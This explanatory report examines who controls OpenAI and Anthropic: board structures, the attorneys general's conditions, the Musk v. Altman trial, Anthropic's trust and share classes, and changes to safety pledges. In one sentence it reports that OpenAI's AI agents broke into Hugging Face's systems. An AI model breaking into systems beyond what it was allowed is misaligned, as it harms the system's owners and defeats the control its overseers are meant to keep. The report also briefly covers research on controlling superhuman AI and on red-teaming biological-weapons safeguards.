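OpenAI's board also gave up part of its power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, a power explained in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Under the old deal, that decision would have ended Microsoft's access to new technology. An independent panel of experts must now verify any such declaration, though Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or define AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025).

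### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains its promises to the state, and made similar promises to Delaware. The main ones concern control of the board and decisions about safety.

The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors.

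The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, whereas a PBC's directors usually have to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, or halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

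OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and to meet regularly with Bonta's office.

These protections have gaps. The Foundation's directors can give up the Class N shares. They must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to any loss of the right to appoint directors. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop them. He also relied on information from OpenAI when he accepted that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, although Delaware hired its own financial adviser.

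A more immediate weakness is that the same people run both organisations. When the conversion closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, whereas at Anthropic a separate trust elects most of the directors. Directors who have approved a plan at the company are unlikely to overrule themselves at the Foundation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer the publication's questions about how the Foundation would stay independent. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it does keep the Foundation's directors informed about the company.

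### What the safety committee has done with its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The old board tried to do this in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but his return supports Weissman's doubts.

The best evidence that the nonprofit has some real control is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. A short delay before a launch costs a company much less than cancelling a profitable model.

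Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's record that September, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The campaigners could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. They also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, though the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. A few part-time directors can hardly follow thousands of decisions about testing and security, so they depend on the company to tell them which ones matter.

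The campaigners also complained that OpenAI had not yet named the second Foundation-only director it had promised within a year. OpenAI then chose Paul Christiano, its former safety researcher and a past adviser to Open Philanthropy. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he has no vote on the company's. He also joined the safety committee. OpenAI therefore again has a director with long-standing ties to effective altruism's main funder, though he is one of eleven directors and has fewer allies on the board than Toner and McCauley had.

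### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breaching a charitable trust by misusing money he gave for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the defendants to hand over as much as $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). He also asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

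Musk, who had donated $38 million, told the jury the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity". Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which helped Musk's argument about enrichment, especially since Brockman had admitted in 2017 that the prospect of money was affecting his judgement.

Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI after failing to get control. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. They also used messages showing that Zilis, by then the mother of four of Musk's children, had kept him informed while she sat on OpenAI's board. Musk's lawyer attacked Altman's honesty. Asked if he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." Toner and McCauley testified about why they had dismissed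 Altman.

On 18 May, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, so OpenAI had to show that any harm dated from before 5 August 2021 for the first claim and 5 August 2022 for the second. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was 14 November 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The emails help explain why OpenAI's defence worked. Musk had heard about the plan for capped returns in 2018 and had seen the draft announcement in March 2019. He texted Altman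 in October 2022 to call OpenAI's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch", but by then he had known about the for-profit company for more than three years.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He is right that the jury did not decide whether he had been wronged. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form. They did not say whether the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not rule that Musk's claims failed because he had wanted a for-profit company himself in 2017, a point OpenAI had emphasized.

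The verdict also leaves open whether the 2025 conversion gave the nonprofit a fair price and whether the Foundation really controls the company. Musk sued as a donor over events that were years old. The attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks the promises it made to them, and under its terms, California's memorandum doesn't settle anyone's rights in other cases.

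## Who controls Anthropic?

An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Unlike OpenAI, the company has no nonprofit parent. Its seven co-founders own only about an eighth of the company, but they control the election of the other three directors and most other shareholder votes. Investors who bought shares in the November 2026 listing can vote but can't outvote the founders. There is also a way to dissolve the trust that involves the founders.

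### What the law asks of the directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), as OpenAI's for-profit arm has been since 2025. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the company's aims and the powers of its shares, defines its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must weigh this purpose, shareholders' returns, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

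The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each of these. Suppose a new model is ready to sell, but some researchers want two more months of tests. The directors could legally wait, even though the delay costs shareholders money. They could probably also defend releasing the model by arguing that the benefits to users outweigh a small risk.

In 2023 Anthropic explained why it wanted more than the legal status of a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's directors may act for the public, but they don't answer to it. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer, just as people downstream of a factory have none with the factory. Anthropic expected AI to create enormous externalities, meaning effects on such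 outsiders, both good and bad, before laws could adapt. It therefore wanted a majority of its directors to answer to people with no money at stake in the company.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with lawyers from Yale, Harvard and the firm Wilson Sonsini. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for named people, but the LTBT is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim, in this case the same as Anthropic's.

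The trust holds a special Anthropic stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic phased this right in, so that the number of directors the trust could elect would rise over time and as the company raised money, and would reach a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, but needed more checks as it matured and affected more outsiders. The delay also gave Anthropic time to correct the design, which it called an experiment.

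Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing for the listing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they can't halt the release of a model. They have to work through the directors they choose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The directors chosen by the trust could then try to stop the transfer. In an extreme case, the trustees could replace their directors with people willing to dismiss Dario Amodei.

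Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first group had several ties to effective altruism. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, part of the umbrella group for several of the movement's organisations. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, had advised Open Philanthropy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell. The other two were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action.

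Only Shah remained from the first group by October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, and the fifth seat was empty. Christiano, the technical alignment researcher in the first group, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

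### The seven seats on the board

The table shows the board as loops described it on 7 October 2026, three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. It also shows how the power to fill each seat changed with the listing.

| Seats | Directors in early October 2026 | Who elected them then | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Holders of common shares | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders control |
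| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Investors with voting preferred shares | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders control |
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust | The trust |

The last column is based on NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), which reports that the founders effectively control the three seats the trust cannot fill. Earlier investors have therefore lost the one seat they could fill.

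One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had appointed Narasimhan only in April, so its choices filled all four seats for a few weeks at most. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided a vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. The trust had a right to choose a majority of the board, but it didn't have a majority while the seat was empty.

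*Who controls powerful AI?*, written by Reuters reporters and published by KSL, describes the directors' duties. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, made up the board's safety and risk committee in late October. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law to require such a committee at AI startups. Anthropic has one voluntarily, though neither Narasimhan nor Liddell made his career in AI safety.

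The trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuse it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee.

### Five classes of shares

The founders' voting control is recent. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give them extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. A month later, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan.

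Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. Only two carry economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits and value.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
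| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the co-founders own, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |

If Amazon or Google sells its nonvoting Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer, the stock generally converts to Class A, which has voting rights. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, so giving the fund shares hasn't given the company a block of votes.

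The number of votes on the single F share depends on how many votes the other shares carry. If the other shares carry 1 billion votes, those are 49.9% of the total, and the F share carries the remaining 50.1%, or about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic later issued enough Class A stock to double the other votes to 2 billion, the F share would carry about 2.008 billion, and the founders would still have 50.1%.

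The F share votes on matters put to shareholders in general, including shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust doesn't control. It has no vote on the trust's four directors. In an ordinary Delaware company, shareholders also vote on mergers and most changes to the certificate of incorporation. Popular AI warns against adding the powers of Class T and Class F together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

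The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, these make up about an eighth of all existing shares and a larger fraction of Class A shares, since the total includes other classes. If all seven founders voted the same way, they would have at least 56% of the votes on general matters. Dario Amodei's stake was about 2% of the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), so his control depends far more on the extra votes than on his own shares.

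### Who decides how the founders vote?

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote the F share, so any four can decide its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't one of the seven and has no part in the decision.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the F share follows the Class A vote. For example, if six founders remain and split three to three, and 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the F share's votes would also go in favour and 30% against. Ordinary shareholders would then in effect decide the outcome.

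The 50.1% share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders can keep the whole share even as their number shrinks. If only three were left, two of them could apparently direct it.

The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but this would hardly reduce their control of the company. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the F vote. The remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth some $400 million at the offer price.

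After the F share lapses, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. American companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Most large companies have since moved to yearly elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust would still elect a majority of the board.

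### How the trust could be overruled

Anthropic left a way to remove the trust. Its 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company gave no percentages. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who helped design the trust explained that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

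In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call this a "kill switch" and see a good reason for it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left an independent board to guard the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the board harmed both investors and the mission it was meant to protect. People who can't be removed may misuse their power or misjudge how to use it, even if they have no financial interest.

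The conditions for overruling the trust have changed since then, or at least the public descriptions of them have.

| Date | Who had to agree | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A supermajority of shareholders that would grow over time | Anthropic's announcement |
| Early October 2026 | The trust itself, plus supermajorities of several share classes, to turn Class T into ordinary stock | The certificate, as loops read it |
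| After the listing | All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, to dissolve the trust | NPR's account |

In October, loops found nothing in the certificate that let shareholders overrule the trust, and concluded that the failsafe had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The inference is reasonable because Anthropic had said a failsafe existed, but nobody outside the company could check its terms.

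The latest rule is also unclear. If "a majority of voting shareholders" means an ordinary vote, the founders' F share would be enough by itself, making the second condition redundant. But Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control.

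The most likely explanation is that employees vote separately through their Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that this stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says its holders vote on specified protections. If employees do vote separately, the founders need their support to remove the trust. This is an inference from several descriptions, and the cover of the prospectus states only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters".

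Under the 2023 terms, impatient investors could in principle have gathered enough shares to remove the trustees. On either reading, they now need the founders' agreement, and by NPR's account a single founder can refuse. But the founders may be the people the trustees most need to restrain. Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests. The trust's directors could vote for the delay, and the founders and employees could respond by removing the trust.

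Employees judging such a dispute would have a financial stake in the outcome. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion. Many may care more about safety than money, but a delay that hurt the share price would cost them a great deal.

### The case against the design

Critics complain that the trust has been slow to use its power. Anthropic originally planned to have the first trust-elected director in 2023. Kreps, apparently the first, left in May 2026 after about two years, so he joined roughly a year later than planned. His seat was still empty in October, about five months later, and one of the trust's five places was also vacant. A body whose main power is choosing directors shouldn't leave a seat unfilled for long, though it is surely difficult to find someone with the right experience and no conflict of interest when so many people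 invest in AI or work with it.

They also object to secrecy. When loops wrote, the trust agreement was private, and so was a separate Voting Agreement that the trust seems to have signed. The certificate mentions the Voting Agreement but not its contents. That agreement could commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way, which would matter a lot to anyone relying on the trustees' independence. There is no evidence that it does, but Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing both documents. This is what loops asked for and thought Anthropic might do as part of the listing.

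Another complaint is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The four trustees in October had distinguished careers in health, foreign policy, economics and physics, and Stubbs advises the American government on science and national security. They could ask good questions about institutions and risk, but judging a test for dangerous behaviour takes different knowledge. Trustees who lack it will have to rely on outside advisers or the company's own researchers.

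The change also left the trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, with fewer ties to effective altruism (EA), one of the communities that Anthropic grew out of. In 2023, critics who saw Anthropic as an EA organisation had some reason to suspect that EA ran the trust. By the time of the listing, only the chair had a clear tie to the movement, through his old job at GiveWell. People who worry about extinction from AI may regret the change, since they lost the trustee with the most experience of the problem.

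The complaint about founder control is the most serious. Anthropic calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and investors have to take this on trust. The founders have long records of concern about AI. But they are also the managers the board supervises, and a costly safety decision could reduce the value of their own shares. Even well-intentioned founders can misjudge a risk after years of competing with OpenAI, and shareholders who disagree with them can do little except sell.

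### The case for the design

The founders' control protects Anthropic from pressure from ordinary shareholders. If the company delayed a profitable model, an activist fund couldn't buy enough shares to replace the board. Someone who thinks the stock market is the main threat to safety would rather have the votes held by seven people who left OpenAI over safety than by index funds.

Founder control is also common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors needn't expect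 to lose by founder control, though it doesn't prove that founder control helps, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand it most easily.

Unusually, Anthropic's founders gave up the power to elect most of the board. Founders who control a company can typically elect every director, but Anthropic's founders can't while the trust exists. They have to agree among themselves to dissolve it, so a founder with doubts about dissolving it has real power to protect the trustees. The trustees have no shares whose value depends on their decisions.

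Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's oversight. KSL reports that if someone who isn't bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. These wouldn't replace the trustees' supervision, and directors would again balance interests largely as they saw fit, but a shareholder who sued them could rely on the provisions.

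### Would it survive a crisis like OpenAI's?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the dismissal failed because staff and Microsoft would not accept it. Anthropic's design removes some of the weaknesses that the crisis exposed. Its trustees are a separate group from the directors, so they could replace directors who were afraid to act or who handled a dismissal badly. Anthropic also buys compute from several large suppliers, none as dominant as Microsoft was at OpenAI, so a single partner would find it harder to hire the whole staff and give them the same computers and technology.

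Staff pressure could also defeat the directors at Anthropic, perhaps more easily than it did at OpenAI. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters had to threaten to leave before the directors gave way. Anthropic's founders still hold senior posts throughout the company, and if they rejected a decision by the trust's directors, they could threaten to resign together. They might not need to, because they and the employees may be able to dissolve the trust lawfully. The trustees know this and may avoid a confrontation they expect to lose.

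A vacancy among the trust's directors at Anthropic weakens the side meant to check the chief executive, whereas unfilled seats at OpenAI helped the directors who wanted to dismiss Altman.

OpenAI's directors also failed to explain themselves, and their opponents offered their own explanations instead. A listed company has to disclose quickly that its chief executive has left, but it doesn't have to fully explain why. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade thousands of employees within days that a dismissal was justified. Most of the trustees have demanding careers elsewhere, and two had served for less than six months when the company went public.

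## Where did commercial pressure change what these companies did?

Competition gradually ended OpenAI's habit of publishing its methods, and it probably helps explain why OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence never got the computing power it had been told to expect. Anthropic lost something by holding back its first chatbot in 2022 and by refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026. But in 2026 it also withdrew its promise never to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, arguing that its rivals might not stop.

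Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor, said before Anthropic's listing that the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The most useful cases are therefore those where keeping a promise meant losing money, time or political favour. There are few such cases at DeepMind because Google never gave it the independence to make those decisions.

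### OpenAI stops publishing its methods

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". But in its 2018 Charter, it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

The first big test was GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

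Safety explains OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 better than money does. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time, and it released the full model after setting up its capped-profit company and taking $1 billion from Microsoft, when it had more reason to keep it private. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound impressive. By August, two graduate students had published their own copy, so withholding the original was doing less and less good.

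OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began offering access to it through a commercial API the next month. It said it didn't release the weights because selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and an API let it cut off customers who misused the model. The ability to stop misuse is a real safety advantage, but the argument about size is weak because universities and cloud companies could have run the model. That September, OpenAI also gave Microsoft, a large investor, an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Safety may justify keeping a model from the public, but it doesn't explain giving one investor privileged access.

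OpenAI published GPT-3's size and architecture, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past.

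A rich competitor could have learned a lot from the details withheld about GPT-4, but a scammer couldn't have built the model from a description of its architecture, because training it costs far too much. Keeping methods secret therefore protects a company's lead but does little to prevent ordinary misuse. It might still reduce risk by slowing the race between developers, roughly as Sutskever had argued in private in 2016. In that case, secrecy serves both safety and self-interest, so outsiders can't tell which was the reason for it. Google and Anthropic didn't publish the size of their leading models either.

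OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Competition, which had earlier helped to close OpenAI's models, contributed to this change. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights, Sam Altman had written that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness.

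OpenAI took the safety objection seriously this time. It postponed the release for more tests and tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking by retraining it. The retrained model still fell short of the level OpenAI considered high-risk. The release also put little of OpenAI's revenue at risk, because the company kept its best models for paying customers and launched GPT-5 two days later. By contrast, Stability AI, which had given away the weights of its main product, had run short of money the year before.

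### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem.

The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had obtained "to date", meaning by mid-2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI's compute then quadrupled every year, it would have 256 times as much after four years, and the pledged amount would be less than 0.1% of the total. The pledge was still unusually specific for an AI company, and it was a lot of chips for a new research team.

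In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic.

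Demand for ChatGPT is the obvious commercial explanation. Chips were scarce, and OpenAI couldn't use the ones it assigned to long-term research to serve customers or train its next model. Alternatively, OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of the compute later in the four-year pledge, or the new team may not have been ready to use so much at once. Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman in November 2023 probably also weakened his team's requests for compute.

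None of this explains why OpenAI later made the pledge much looser. In August 2024 Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. That could include filters and tests for products that OpenAI would have had to make safe anyway, whereas the original pledge was for one research problem with no customers.

### Claude waits

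Anthropic had its first Claude model months before ChatGPT appeared. In a March 2023 statement of its views, it wrote that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude gave OpenAI the big advantage of being first to offer a good chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became the product most people associated with AI. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Nobody knows how well Claude would have done if it had come out earlier.

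Anthropic didn't publish its explanation for the delay until it had a product to sell, and it also had practical reasons to wait. The company was still small and had never served millions of users. But it had just closed a large funding round, and a startup in that position would usually rush out a working product. Anthropic's rich backers meant it could afford to be cautious, so it is hard to tell whether it waited on principle. Still, the decision fits what its founders were saying at the time about not wanting to start a race.

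The restraint didn't stop companies from competing to release chatbots first. The New York Times reported in early 2023 that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because its executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before them.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed that it had promised never to release a model more capable than its competitors' best. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, said so after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had talked to Dario Amodei in October 2022, also had the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for its own research but sell only the second best, and would wait for someone else to move first.

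Anthropic's closest public statement was narrower. In March 2023 it wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and gave this as a reason for not publishing some of its research. The statement expressed a wish about the pace of the whole field and didn't mention product releases. But in a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained the next month, Anthropic proposed building a model ten times more capable than any then available, and predicted that companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

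Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as setting new industry benchmarks, which settled the matter in practice. Without a written promise, it is unfair to say Anthropic broke one. But people gave the company money, labour and goodwill partly because of what they thought Amodei had told them, so it benefited from an understanding it never had to put in writing.

Amodei now says openly that being ahead helps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He admits mistakes but thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often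 given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic made its most important promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy divided precautions into "AI Safety Levels". Once a model became capable enough to need a higher level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards in place or stop. In an October 2024 summary, the company described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

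Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes since then. The main ones are:

| Version | Loosened or removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three; fixed margin between test results and danger thresholds | Threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research; reports on models' capabilities and safeguards |
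| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, at the third safety level | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unconditional promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Public safety goals and regular risk reports |
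| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance | Duty to disclose when a public report has redactions |

Some of the earlier changes look like ordinary corrections. For example, Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The May 2025 change is harder to accept because Anthropic relaxed the standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it sold under that standard. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that few employees could steal a model and that theft by insiders hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address.

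The February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's basic logic by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, those companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

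The argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it had competitors and made the promise anyway. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before anyone could see what it would have to give up to keep it.

The policy does keep some conditional promises to delay:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead and about to build a "highly capable" model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
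- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic has no obligation to wait in the hardest case, a close race with at least one careless rival. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway, but that leaves the decision to the managers the original promise was supposed to bind.

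*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post, bluntly gives a commercial explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its one binding commitment. It notes that Anthropic then raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. The order of events doesn't prove that investors caused the change. But Anthropic was about to ask them for tens of billions of dollars, so it had a strong interest in not being bound to stop while its rivals continued.

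Anthropic's additions have some value. Outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their disagreements, and employees can report suspected violations anonymously. One goal it set in February 2026 was to find more ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals, grades itself on them and can change them, and it says they are "not hard commitments".

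### The research threshold

The new policy was soon tested. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, because models that improve their successors could bring on every other danger much sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research.

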